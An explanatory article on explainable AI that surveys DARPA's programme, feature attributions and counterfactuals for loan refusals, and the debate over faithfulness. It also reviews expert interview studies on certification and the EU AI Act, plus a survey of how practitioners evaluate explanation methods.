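# How experts disagree about explainable AI, and how their disagreement compares with the research literature

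## What explainable AI is and what it promises

Explainable artificial intelligence (explainable AI, or XAI) is a set of methods meant to help people understand how a machine-learning system behaves or why it gave a particular output. Many such systems are black boxes, meaning that a person may have all the code and every learned number and still be unable to follow how the system gets from input to output. A bank, for example, may know that its model rates an applicant a poor risk without knowing why. Researchers have developed dozens of techniques for explaining these systems, but experts disagree about whether the explanations are any good and whether a simpler model would have made them unnecessary.

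### Origins

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) traces the abbreviation XAI to a 2004 paper by van Lent and colleagues. It caught on more than ten years later, when DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, adopted it. DARPA drew up its programme in 2015 and the research ran from 2017 to 2021, according to *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), a retrospective by people who worked on it. DARPA's programme page, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, gives two goals: models that are easier to explain and still predict well, and users who can understand, "appropriately trust" and manage them. Trust has to be appropriate because a user who trusts a system too much is worse off than before.

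Eleven teams built systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe three approaches open to the teams: altering neural networks so that they learn more explainable features, using models with a more readable structure from the start, or probing a finished black box from outside to infer a simpler, approximate model of it. They justified this range with a graph on which the most accurate methods are the least explainable. They called the graph "notional", meaning that it was a sketch rather than a measurement. Whether the trade-off exists later became a central point of dispute.

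DARPA also insisted on testing explanations on people. Turek's DARPA slides, *Explainable AI (XAI)*, report 12,700 participants across the user studies. Participants preferred systems that explained their decisions. Their performance improved only when the task was hard enough for an explanation to help, and the effort of reading explanations could hinder them. The slides give no effect sizes, so they show the direction of the results but little about their strength.

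In Europe the push came from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016. Many researchers read it as giving people a "right to explanation" of automated decisions about them. Lipton (2016) pointed out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that nobody had settled what form such an explanation should take, or how to prove that it was correct and not merely soothing. More broadly, he complained that papers called their models "interpretable" as if the word had one agreed meaning, when it covered several aims that sometimes conflict.

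### One refused loan, explained five ways

In *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020) simulated a lender using real data from Lending Club, a platform that connects borrowers with investors. They took 71,938 three-year loans at 13% interest and used 70% of them to train a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. Their simulated lender refused anyone whose estimated chance of default was above 23%, although Lending Club had issued every loan in the data. One refused applicant, "Loan 1" in the paper, had asked for $28,000.

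A feature attribution gives each input a number for its contribution to the output. The researchers computed one with SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The loan amount came out as the most important reason for refusing Loan 1, but the applicant still cannot tell whether a smaller loan or a higher income would have been enough for approval.

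For another applicant, Loan 4, the SHAP weights don't show whether changing one feature would be enough to get the loan. Fernández-Loría and colleagues restricted SHAP to two features, loan amount and income, and each received a weight of 0.5. Changing either one would have secured the loan. If the lender were stricter, with a threshold 2.5 percentage points lower, the applicant would have to change both, but each weight would still be 0.5.

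A counterfactual explanation states what would have to change for the decision to change. Loan 1 had six of them. In the simplest, the lender would have approved the loan if the applicant had requested $16,122 less, which would have made it average-sized. Another required an income $9,065 higher and a credit history 92 months longer, which would have brought both up to average. Some counterfactuals are more useful than others, because the applicant can ask for less money but cannot produce 92 more months of credit history.

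They also depend on which borrowers the applicant is compared with, a choice the applicant never sees. When Fernández-Loría and colleagues compared Loan 1 with approved applicants of a similar profile instead of the average borrower, the loan amount was no longer part of the explanation. The only remaining reason was an income $32,568 lower than expected. The advice had changed from "borrow less" to "earn more", although the model and the refusal were the same. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* (2021) notes that such advice holds only if the lender is still using the same model when the applicant comes back.

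An explanation by similar cases shows earlier applicants with nearly the same figures and what happened to them. *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (2019) describes a loan officer using this kind of explanation to check a recommendation by looking at similar people who received the same decision. If the recommendation is to refuse, the officer would look for close matches who failed to repay, and could judge whether the comparison is fair. The explanation is probably less useful to the applicant, because other people's records do not show which of the applicant's own figures led to the refusal.

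A concept-based explanation uses broader ideas that people already know, such as "a history of late payment", instead of raw inputs. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018) took a similar approach in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, their entry to a competition held by FICO, the American credit-scoring company. They sorted 23 inputs into ten groups with names such as Delinquency and TradeOpenTime. They do not call these groups concepts, but the groups serve the same purpose. For one person with an estimated 95.2% risk of default, Delinquency and TradeOpenTime contributed most, with 1.973 and 1.947 points.

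The model that Chen and colleagues built is also an inherently interpretable scoring rule, meaning that a person can follow its decision logic directly. A printed table assigns points to each input. One input is an outside estimate of the applicant's creditworthiness, where higher is better. An estimate of 63 or lower adds 1.799 points towards default, an estimate of 71 to 75 adds 0.269, and an estimate above 80 subtracts 1.094.

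The model adds up the points within each group and converts each sum into a probability of default. It then weights these ten probabilities, adds them and converts the total into a final probability. A refused applicant could check every step with a calculator.

Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on FICO's data. *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending* (2021) reports 73.8% accuracy for a later version of the model, and no model in the comparison did better. Chen and colleagues note that every input in this dataset already means something to a person, and that most algorithms perform about equally well on such data. The result may therefore not generalise to photographs and free text, which do not come in that form.

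### Explaining a model, or building one that people can read

Attributions and counterfactuals are usually post hoc explanations, meaning a separate procedure produces them after training without changing the model. Their practical appeal is that people can keep an accurate model and still get an explanation. Lipton observes that people explain their own decisions in much the same way, giving reasons without access to what their brains did. A scoring rule needs no separate procedure because the model itself is the explanation.

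Consumer lenders often already use readable models. *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations for Scorecard modelling* notes that research papers tend to explain loan refusals made by black-box models, while banks in practice use scorecards that regulators have approved. The simulated lender that refused Loan 1 also used a logistic regression with twelve inputs, which few people would call opaque. Its applicants still had reason to ask for an explanation, because knowing how a model works in general does not immediately show what would reverse a particular decision.

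A global explanation covers the model's behaviour as a whole, as the points table does, and a local explanation covers a single output. A weakness of local explanations is that the reason given for one output may not hold for another. A lender might refuse one person for having "too many accounts open" while approving another with just as many. Chen and colleagues therefore searched for reasons that had no exceptions in their data. One of their rules covers 700 people with an external risk estimate below 63 and a revolving-credit burden above 73, and the model predicted a high risk of default for all of them.

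Lipton separates three standards for calling a model readable: a person can work through the entire calculation in reasonable time, each part has an intuitive meaning, or the training procedure has known mathematical properties. A model's type does not determine whether it is readable, since a linear model with thousands of inputs fails the first standard, and a compact neural network could be easier to follow than a very deep decision tree.

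### Faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness

Suppose the applicant hears that the bank refused the loan because their income was too low. This explanation sounds right and most people would accept it, but income may not have affected the decision.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) use the usual terms for this distinction: faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. They give the example of a program that learns from human-written explanations to write justifications for a model's output. The justifications will read well, but nothing ties them to the model's reasoning. This could be a serious problem in court, where a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive but false explanation may be worse placed than one who sees no explanation.

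Usefulness is also a separate property. An explanation is useful if people do their task better with it than without it. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains its answers by highlighting parts of a text. It highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though every explanation was false by design. An experiment in which users do better with explanations is therefore no evidence that the explanations are faithful.

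Researchers test explanations indirectly instead of asking people whether an explanation looks right, since anyone who knew how the model worked would not need one. They might delete the inputs an explanation ranks highest and see whether the output changes, or check how often a simplified model makes the same decisions as the original.

Jacovi and Goldberg apply the same scepticism to models reputed to be interpretable. Some researchers had treated "attention", the weights a language network gives to different words, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg also think the field sets itself an impossible standard, because an explanation simpler than the model must lose something, and a critic can always find a case where it fails. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given task or type of input. This seems more productive,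 though in 2020 they left how to measure that faithfulness to future work.

### The promises, and three positions on them

*Reviewing the Need for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (xAI)* (Gerlings, Shollo and Constantiou, 2020) counts six motives for explainable AI in the literature, several of which overlap. Sorting the promises by who stands to benefit also gives six: error detection, justified trust, better joint decisions, the ability to contest a decision, proof for a regulator and scientific insight.

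The promise that explanations will help find errors is mainly for developers. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and rated patients with asthma as lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. A doctor could notice the problem by seeing how the model treated asthma, but checking its accuracy on past records would not reveal it.

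Explainable AI promises the people who work alongside a system justified trust and better joint decisions. Trust is the vaguer of the two, and Lipton argues that if it means only confidence that the model performs well, a good enough accuracy figure should supply it and an explanation adds nothing. A more testable version is appropriate reliance, which means following the system's advice when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. This should lead to better joint decisions, with the person and the system together doing better than they would without explanations. Turek reports that explanations helped more when the AI was incorrect, which is when they have to help for joint decisions to improve.

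Explainable AI promises the refused applicant a chance to contest the decision. Lipton says this requires that the explanation contain claims someone could show to be false, and that there be a way to change the decision if they are. "Your income is $9,065 below average" meets the first condition because the applicant can dispute it with a payslip, whereas a weight of 0.5 gives them little to dispute. Lipton found that hardly any published work on interpretability dealt with contesting decisions.

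Regulators want evidence that a system's decisions are defensible and lawful. Many papers suggest that explanations will provide it, but Gerlings and colleagues found no significant empirical studies showing that they do. Scientists hope explanations will give them testable hypotheses about the world. An explanation can reveal that a model relies on a link between two things, but it cannot show that one causes the other.

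Explainable AI can fulfill one of these promises without fulfilling the others. *AI Explainability 360* (2021), which describes an IBM software toolkit, illustrates this with a credit application. The data scientist gets a rule-based model to inspect as a whole, the bank customer gets a justification of their own result, and neither explanation would help the other person much.

Expert opinion divides along the same lines. An optimist about a promise thinks the methods already deliver it or will with further work, while a sceptic doubts that present methods do. The same expert can be optimistic about finding errors and sceptical about proof for a regulator. A conditional supporter accepts explanations for some purposes and rejects them for others. Lipton is close to this position. He thinks post hoc explanations can be informative, but warns that developers who tune them to please users may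 end up with misleading ones.

### Four debates in the literature

The review by Gerlings and colleagues shows that researchers were already arguing about these matters in 2020. They searched seven databases for work published since 2016, found 221 articles and kept 64, in which they identified four recurring debates.

1. Why explainable AI is needed. The six motives belong here, along with disagreement over what "explanation" and "interpretation" mean.
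2. Completeness against interpretability. A full and accurate account of a model may be beyond its audience, while a simple one may persuade people of something untrue.
3. What makes an explanation suitable for humans. Social scientists stress that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, and want a few causes, not a list of probabilities. Much technical work starts from what can be extracted from the model.
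4. Which techniques should produce explanations. Some researchers favour models that are transparent from the start, and others favour post hoc tools such as SHAP and LIME, which fits a simple model around a single prediction.

Gerlings and colleagues left "interpretable" out of their search terms and discarded papers concerned only with technical performance, so they probably missed much of the work on readable models. They still found a gap that matters for all four debates. Most papers dealt with explanations for either developers or lay users, and few dealt with explanations for the doctors, loan officers or auditors who might have to act on them.

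## Certification experts divided over the same methods

A manufacturer of safety equipment has to show that its product meets a standard, which is harder when the product contains a neural network. Some researchers have proposed using explainable AI to provide the missing evidence. In *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI*, Fresz, Göbels and colleagues (2024) asked 15 experts whether it could provide this evidence.

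The researchers, from two Fraunhofer institutes and the University of Stuttgart, held the interviews from January to March 2024. They used their professional networks to find people who knew both AI certification and XAI. All 15 experts came from or lived in Germany, Austria or Switzerland. The researchers discarded two further interviews with people who turned out to know too little.

The paper rates each expert from 0 to 4 in XAI and in certification. Five have the highest rating in XAI, given to active researchers, and six have the highest rating in certification. Only one has the highest rating in both. The paper calls the experts P1 to P15 and gives few details about their jobs, because the field is small enough that readers could otherwise recognise them.

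### What a certifier needs

In certification, an independent body checks that a product or company meets the requirements of a standard. IEC 61508 is the general standard for electronics with a safety function, and ISO 26262 is the version for cars. The manufacturer identifies situations that could endanger people, rates how dangerous they are and takes measures against design errors. It also has to show that the probability of failure from random faults, such as a failing component, stays below a set limit.

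The certifier compares this evidence with the standard. Incomplete evidence may leave out a situation in which the product kills someone, and if the evidence is false, the certificate will not accurately describe the product on sale.

P5 named two assumptions that make this manageable for ordinary software. Testers assume that similar inputs produce similar behaviour, so one test can stand for many. They also assume a competent programmer wrote the code, so its errors will not be wildly unpredictable. Neither assumption holds for a neural network, because it is hard to say which inputs the network treats as similar, and nobody explicitly programmed its decisions.

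Explanations appear to offer another way to certify machine-learning software. ISO 21448, a further standard for road vehicles, already recommends checking whether such software bases its decisions on relevant data rather than on accidental features of the data. According to Fresz and colleagues, a manufacturer could turn this check into a pass-or-fail test.

### Two camps of unequal size

Fresz and colleagues describe two main groups. One expected explanations to have little influence on certification. Some of its members thought certification would rely on other checks instead, such as minimum performance figures. Others believed that explanation methods are not, and cannot become, robust or comprehensive enough for complex systems, partly because explanations of such systems are too intricate to be useful.

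The other group notably included people who had used the methods successfully. They argued that certification exists to prevent harmful defects, and that explanations help developers find defects early. They wanted explanations to count as evidence even without a numerical score, but only as a small part of it. Testing and formal verification (mathematical proof that a system has a particular property) would continue, and human inspectors would remain essential.

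The paper does not give the size of each group, but its appendix summarises every interview. Ten of the 15 summaries describe XAI as a helpful asset in certification. Two more do so conditionally. P12 wanted clear guidelines first, and P14 said that people must interpret the explanations and have access to the model and its data. Of the other three, P4 preferred inherently interpretable models, P6 saw a real role for XAI only if it came with guarantees, and P10 put more hope in formal verification and performance figures.

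The experts therefore split about twelve to three. Most of the twelve are conditional supporters who accept explanations for finding errors but not as proof of safety, and none of the experts expected a high impact.

| Expected impact on certification | Active XAI researchers (5) | Other experts (10) |
|---|---|---|
| Medium to high | 1 | 0 |
| Medium | 4 | 4 |
| Low to medium | 0 | 3 |
| Low | 0 | 3 |

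These ratings are probably the researchers' own reading of each conversation, because the published interview guide has no question that asks for one.

The appendix only weakly supports the idea that success with XAI makes people favour it. Four of the six experts whose summaries mention a success expected at least a medium impact, compared with five of the other nine. P10 had obtained useful explanations for images but still expected a low impact. Some of the other nine may also have had successes that their summaries omit.

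The experts divided more clearly by occupation, since all five active XAI researchers expected at least a medium impact. They may understand the methods best, or they may be inclined to favor their own field, but fifteen interviews are not enough to tell which.

### Finding a fault and proving there is none

The two groups agree about much of the technology. According to thirteen summaries, XAI is not yet where it should be, and according to a fourteenth, P3's, "true" explanations will not be possible. Only P14 called the state of the art good, citing the theoretical guarantees behind some methods, especially Integrated Gradients, a feature attribution method for neural networks. Those guarantees cover how the method divides credit for the model's output among its inputs, so a certifier could not conclude from them that the model is safe.

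The groups' underlying disagreement is about how much a certifier can do with an imperfect explanation. An explanation method can be good enough to find errors but too weak to show that none remain. Suppose an explanation suggests that a model recognises faulty parts by a mark in the corner of the photograph. The developer can test this without trusting the method, by covering the mark and seeing whether the output changes. If the explanation shows nothing suspicious, the certifier learns much less, because the method may have missed a fault.

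In two of the six successes in the appendix, explanations exposed faults. P7 found errors in an image application, and P14 found bias in a text application. In P3's project, explanations revealed new clusters in the data, which subject specialists judged sensible. The other three summaries describe useful explanations but no discoveries. P11, for example, used SHAP for internal communication.

The failures were more varied. P1's users found the explanations too complex, although other projects succeeded when the team put the explanations in context. The methods P12 tested on time series (measurements taken over time) missed patterns in the signal's frequencies. For P11, counterfactuals failed because too many features were sensitive or impossible to change, much like the 92 extra months of credit history that one counterfactual required of a refused borrower.

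Many interviewees also doubted that explanations make end users trust a system, a benefit often claimed in research papers. A user who cannot follow the model usually cannot follow the explanation method either, so they have to trust two black boxes instead of one. P2 suggested training users in both.

### Can anyone measure explainability?

The experts agreed almost unanimously that explainability cannot truly be measured, now or in the future, or that measuring it would at least require user studies. This is a serious problem for certification, because a certifier can compare a failure rate with a limit but has no comparable unit for how explainable a system is.

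User studies would solve only part of the problem. P1 pointed out that users differ too much for the results to be easy to interpret. A certifier would also want to know both whether operators work more safely with explanations and whether the explanations are correct. A study might show only the first, since a useful explanation need not be faithful.

Researchers have also developed technical tests for explanation methods, but most of the experts did not consider them effective. P7 said the field had produced metrics for testing the methods and then metrics for testing those metrics. Fresz and colleagues give *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett and colleagues, 2020) as an example of work that tests metrics. They suggest that applied researchers could now recommend which method to use in which case.

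The claim that explainability will never be measurable seems too strong. The question in the interview guide was whether it is measurable enough at present to assess in certification, so answering "no" doesn't rule out measuring it later. The experts also repeatedly asked for clear requirements, including specific metrics, which would make little sense if nothing about explanations could be measured. A certifier could start with narrower properties, such as whether a method gives the same explanation when run twice. Some interviewees had used methods that gave different explanations each time.

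### Nobody checks whether the evidence is true

P2 and P6 raised a problem with certification itself. Certifiers check that a manufacturer's evidence satisfies the standard, but they assume the evidence is correct and have no process for checking it.

A manufacturer that uses XAI can submit false evidence without knowing it, and a dishonest one may be able to produce almost any explanation it likes. Fresz and colleagues see two ways to assign responsibility. Manufacturers could guarantee that their explanations are correct, which present methods hardly allow, or certifiers could examine how the explanations were produced, which would require deep knowledge of AI and XAI.

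This objection also applies to the hopeful experts. Even a small piece of evidence has to be true, unless someone can confirm it independently, as the developer did by covering the mark in the photograph.

P1 and P2 also doubted that standards bodies should decide these matters. They considered explainability more a question for society than a technical one, while organisations such as ISO mainly write technical standards. P2 added that committee members have other obligations and may lack the time to keep up with XAI research, so their standards could be out of date by the time they are published.

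### Is AI held to a stricter standard than people?

P3, who has a background in neuroscience, said that people demand more of AI than humans could ever deliver. In P3's view, the only real explanation of an output is the complete calculation that produced it, and anything shorter is at best a justification. Anyone can inspect that calculation, but it may be far too long to understand.

P3 compared this with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. People often decide intuitively and work out their reasons afterwards, and those reasons may not be the real ones. Lipton had used the same observation to argue for post hoc explanations.

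Fresz and colleagues reply that an ideal method would summarise the calculation correctly, perhaps in terms of concepts. Their position is better because, if only a complete calculation counted as an explanation, nobody could explain a storm without simulating every part of the atmosphere. Jacovi and Goldberg avoid this problem by asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose.

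The complaint about a double standard is also weaker in certification than elsewhere. It has some merit when a model replaces a loan officer, whose reasons may be no more reliable than the model's. But certifiers compare machines with other machines, and they have long asked for failure probabilities that nobody could calculate for a human driver. A manufacturer can also put the same model in thousands of cars, so one hidden fault recurs in all of them.

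P1 thought certification might have to change for AI, from meeting fixed thresholds to weighing overall results. Using a system would then be sensible if it is likely to reduce traffic deaths and injuries, and explanations of single decisions would matter much less. But someone has to estimate the injuries before the system is on the road, and there may be little data for a new product.

P8 was most optimistic about feeding explanations back into training. Today, a developer may learn from an explanation that a model relies on the wrong feature but have no simple way to correct it. P8 hoped people could correct the explanation itself and the model would learn from the correction. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde and colleagues, 2023) proposes a similar cycle. A certifier would still have to test the corrected model, but could judge it by its behaviour instead of the explanation.

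### Do the experts mirror the literature?

Many of these views resemble published arguments. They give the papers independent support only if the experts reached them through their own projects rather than from the papers. The resemblance could also come from the researchers, who may have looked for a matching paper after hearing each remark.

All of this seems to have happened to some extent. The experts often used SHAP because it is free and easy to apply, though they knew the published criticisms of it. Five of them do XAI research, so they contribute to the literature that their views might mirror. The experts could also point to the known problem that different methods may explain the same decision differently.

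The researchers supplied many of the references themselves. They print the less common remarks in italics and follow them with context, some of which they added while writing the paper. They cite *Reveal to Revise* in the context for P8's remark. The citation shows that someone had published a similar idea, but not that P8 had tested it or even read *Reveal to Revise*.

Fresz and colleagues also say they chose these remarks for being uncommon in the literature, so P2 and P6's worry about false evidence cannot count as an example of experts mirroring the literature. P3's view is less unusual than this suggests, given what Lipton had already written about human explanations.

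Papers about certification are often more hopeful about XAI than the experts were. Fresz and colleagues cite Martinie (2021), who sees XAI as key to making critical systems transparent to certifiers, and two reviews from 2024 that treat it as a fundamental building block of self-driving cars. But *Certifiable AI* (Landgrebe, 2022) argues that XAI has drifted from its original aim of objective understanding, and proposes specifications, tests and formal logic instead. The three experts who expected XAI to have a low impact are closer to Landgrebe's view.

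The larger group's view is closer to that of *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic and colleagues, 2023), which includes XAI as a potentially necessary part of development. Fresz, Göbels and several of their co-authors also worked on that paper. Because they recruited the interviewees from their own networks, the group's agreement with the paper is weak evidence for its position.

Reports of particular projects are better evidence. P10 and P12 both failed to get what they needed from time series, and the interviewees found that comprehensive research on this kind of data was lacking. P7, P8 and P9, all active XAI researchers, criticised their own field for assuming that users want a complete explanation every time. A doctor typically wants one only in particular cases and has little time to read it. Fresz and colleagues found some studies of mental effort, but say researchers do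 not commonly measure it.

The researchers doubt that interviewing more people with similar knowledge would have changed the result, because the main opinions had converged. That may be true within their own network, but it is weak evidence about experts outside it.

### What the AI Act requires, and from when

Before asking about certification, the interviewers explained that the European Union's AI Act requires "sufficient" explainability. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. According to *From Regulation to Interaction* (Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci, 2025), Article 13 requires that users can interpret a system's outputs appropriately, and Article 14 requires human oversight that prevents undue reliance on them. The Act gives no technical guidance on meeting these requirements, so it is unclear whether a SHAP chart would be enough.

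According to agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies, Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The organisation that uses the AI system, not the company that built it, must give a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

The Act's duties for high-risk AI systems were to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them shortly before that date. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly,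 but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The postponement covers Articles 13 and 14 and the rules that classify systems as high-risk. The amendment leaves Article 86 unchanged. It is unclear how the right in that article works before December 2027, because it depends on a classification that does not yet apply.

One official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. This supports the interviewees' complaint that companies lacked clear requirements, although the standards cover much more than explainability. The European Parliament and Council also make clear that a high-risk system does not automatically need an outside assessment. Where product law allows it, a manufacturer can instead rely on harmonised standards, which the EU recognises as a way to meet its rules. For such products, the committees that P1 and P2 considered poorly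 suited to the task could largely decide what counts as transparent enough.

The amendment moves machinery to a part of Annex I where most of the Act does not apply directly. Machinery law is to incorporate corresponding requirements later.

### Eight European experts on the Act

Dhaini and colleagues interviewed eight people in law, compliance and AI development between December 2024 and March 2025. They had contacted 50 people. All eight were based in Europe and had at least five years' experience.

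Their complaints were much like those of the German-speaking experts. They wanted explanations to suit the person receiving them, and the head of an AI training company thought SHAP was too technical for most end users. Several said that the Act does not define compliance and that few organisations have the skills to use the tools well.

They also feared box-ticking, and a legal researcher expected companies to adopt "superficial explanations just to meet regulations". This prediction is plausible but was untested, because the high-risk duties did not yet apply.

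Two of the eight experts said that making a model more interpretable reduces its accuracy, and one called this a fundamental trade-off. The published extracts contain no measurements to support this claim. Chen and colleagues' interpretable model lost no accuracy on FICO's credit data, so the trade-off is not universal.

The experts asked for more practical remedies: rules tailored to each sector and regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test a system under a regulator's supervision. The 2026 amendment allows the EU's AI Office to set up a sandbox for the whole Union.

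Dhaini and colleagues took their interview prompts from a literature review, which included a legal analysis of XAI by Fresz and others. The experts' answers therefore resemble the literature partly because of the questions they were asked, so this study does not independently confirm the first.

### Legal experts shown real explanations

For *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) contacted about thirty specialists in the GDPR and automated decisions, collected nine valid questionnaires and held six follow-up interviews. They asked participants to imagine being the legal consultant of a bank whose model had refused a customer a loan.

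The model was a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and it was right in 81.5% of test cases. Every participant saw a SHAP chart of the whole model and two of three local explanations: a SHAP chart for the customer, a table of altered applications that would have succeeded, or a pair of rules giving the conditions for refusal and approval. DiCE, a method for generating varied counterfactuals, produced the table, and LORE produced the rules.

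Most participants found the explanations hard to understand and incomplete. They thought the global SHAP chart was the least useful, because it contained nothing about the customer's own case. A small majority considered the DiCE table suitable for contesting the decision, but not for checking that it was lawful and fair. Participants were evenly divided on whether local SHAP was suitable for contesting the decision, and strongly negative about using it to check lawfulness. Only four people assessed LORE, and their views ranged from "not at all" helpful to very helpful.

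Each participant judged two refusals, one where the model had correctly rated the customer a high risk and one where its rating was wrong. Their answers hardly differed between the two cases. This is discouraging for someone trying to contest a decision, since an explanation ought to be most useful when the decision is wrong. With nine participants, though, a modest difference would have been easy to miss.

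State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complies with the GDPR. The regulation gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, but it mentions an explanation only in its preamble, and scholars dispute whether that creates a right to an explanation. One participant thought customers "can contest the decision even if they do not understand the explanation". On that view, a bank could give a poor explanation and still respect the right to contest, as long as someone reviews the complaint properly.

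The study's obvious gap is that lawyers estimated what an average customer would understand, and no customers took part. It also covered only one type of loan, with explanations intended for laypeople. Certifiers with access to the model might learn more from the same methods.

The legal experts raised a problem that the certification experts mostly had not. Two of the six interviewees stressed that customers need a justification as well as an account of how the model works. A bank may correctly tell a customer that a short credit history counted against them, but the customer may also want to know whether the bank is entitled to count it. A more faithful explanation would not answer that question, because it depends on the law and the bank's reasons for using the criterion.

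## Surveys in which users report benefits but few test them

People who have used explanation methods in their own projects tend to speak better of them than the legal experts who judged the refused loans. In *Position*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had worked with such methods. Of these, 26 said the methods had helped at least moderately, but only four had checked the explanations with a user study.

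The same paper examines 617 conference papers on explainability, and few of those include a user study either. Moshkovitz and colleagues conclude that researchers should work out what explanations are for and how to test them before inventing many more methods.

### What the users reported

Each respondent described what they wanted from the explanations in a recent project, which methods they chose, how they checked the results and how much the method helped. Nine of the 43 respondents had used only inherently interpretable models. Moshkovitz and colleagues left these nine out of the main results and reported their answers in an appendix. The head counts below are converted from the paper's percentages. Respondents could choose several answers to a question.

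| Answer | Users of post hoc methods (34) | Users of interpretable models only (9) |
|---|---|---|
| The method helped significantly | 15 | 7 |
| The method helped moderately | 11 | 2 |
| The method helped slightly | 5 | 0 |
| The method did not help at all | 1 | 0 |
| Compared explanations with expert knowledge | 15 | 5 |
| Ran sanity checks suited to the problem | 13 | 4 |
| Used a quantitative measure of correctness | 12 | 0 |
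| Ran a user study | 4 | 3 |
| Did not evaluate correctness | 8 | 0 |
| Did not know how to check explanation quality | 15 | 3 |

Five of the eight who did not evaluate correctness assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations, and the other three were unsure. The most common check, comparing explanations with expert knowledge, has a similar weakness because it tests plausibility more than faithfulness. If a model relies on the wrong feature, a faithful explanation will look wrong to an expert, who may accept an unfaithful one instead.

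People chose methods more often for convenience than for research backing. Of the 34 people, 18 picked a method because it was easy to implement or well documented, 16 because it was popular, and 10 because of rigorous research and testing. Feature attribution was the most widely used type, with 24 users, but those users named 16 different techniques.

Twenty users wanted to understand patterns in data, 20 to increase trust, and 18 to debug or improve a model. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations, the use that the certification experts argued about.

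The group was also mostly academic, with 24 people from universities and six from industry. The questionnaire asked which methods people had used or studied, so some respondents may have been researching a method instead of relying on it. Their satisfaction is weak evidence of how well the methods work in a bank or a factory.

### Nine people who used only readable models

All nine people who used only interpretable models said the models had helped, but none used a quantitative measure of correctness. Moshkovitz and colleagues attribute the lack of measurement to the models themselves, because an interpretable model is its own explanation and nobody has to check that the two agree. Some of the nine gave this reason, while others seem to have thought the question was about usefulness to specialists.

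The nine differed from the larger group in other ways too. Six chose their method for its research backing, and seven intended their explanations for specialists outside machine learning, compared with half of the larger group. All nine had at least three years' experience in machine learning, while nine of the 34 had less. Experience or easier problems might explain their satisfaction just as well as the type of model does.

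Nine people are also too few for a firm comparison. If two of the seven who reported significant help had answered "moderately" instead, the share would have fallen from 78% to 56%, not far above the 44% in the larger group. Cynthia Rudin, a coauthor of the paper, had urged people in a 2019 article to use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes, so the result fits her existing view.

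Three of the nine still did not know how to check an explanation's quality. With a readable model, a reader can tell whether the explanation matches the model but can still misunderstand it.

### What the papers contain

For the other half of the study, Moshkovitz and colleagues used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to read papers from NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, three leading machine-learning conferences. They give the period as 2023 to 2024, although their results table also includes ICLR 2025. They searched abstracts for words such as "explainable" and "interpretability", then used Gemini to select the papers that were mainly about explaining models, which left 617.

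Gemini answered 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper, such as whether it claimed to include a study with real users. The questions covered only what the papers claimed, because the researchers did not trust a language model to judge scientific merit.

On average, 77% of the papers proposed a new method as their main contribution. Only 11% included a user study, and 11% formally defined explainability or interpretability. Technical testing was much more common, and 56% claimed to check faithfulness. These percentages are equally weighted averages over six conferences, so they do not convert to exact numbers of papers.

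The researchers checked Gemini's coding by answering 25 randomly chosen questions themselves. Their answers matched Gemini's on 22 of them (88%). This is a small check on more than 12,000 answers, so the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. An error rate of 12% would also be as large as the share of papers with user studies.

The results were similar across conferences, with user studies in 9% to 11% of papers at each. Gemini was therefore consistent, although it could have made the same mistakes throughout. The user-study figure is probably the more reliable of the two 11% results, because a study with participants is easier to recognise than a formal definition.

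The choice of papers is a bigger problem. Moshkovitz and colleagues criticise post hoc methods, but Gemini classified only a quarter of the papers they counted as mainly about post hoc explanations, and about half as mainly about models that are interpretable by construction. Unless Gemini misunderstood the question, their statistics describe a much wider field than post hoc methods.

The sample also leaves out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common. In a further check of 79 papers from CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 108 from ACL, a language processing conference, nearly 20% of each group included user studies. The share varied by conference, but most of the papers checked at each one had no user study.

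Researchers and users also favour different methods. About 31% of the 617 papers dealt with concept-based explanations, 19% with mechanistic interpretability and 18% with feature attribution or saliency maps. Among the 34 users, 24 worked with feature attribution and four with mechanistic interpretability. Part of the gap may exist because new techniques take time to reach convenient software, but it also means that much new research does little to improve the methods most users already have.

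### How users can be satisfied without testing

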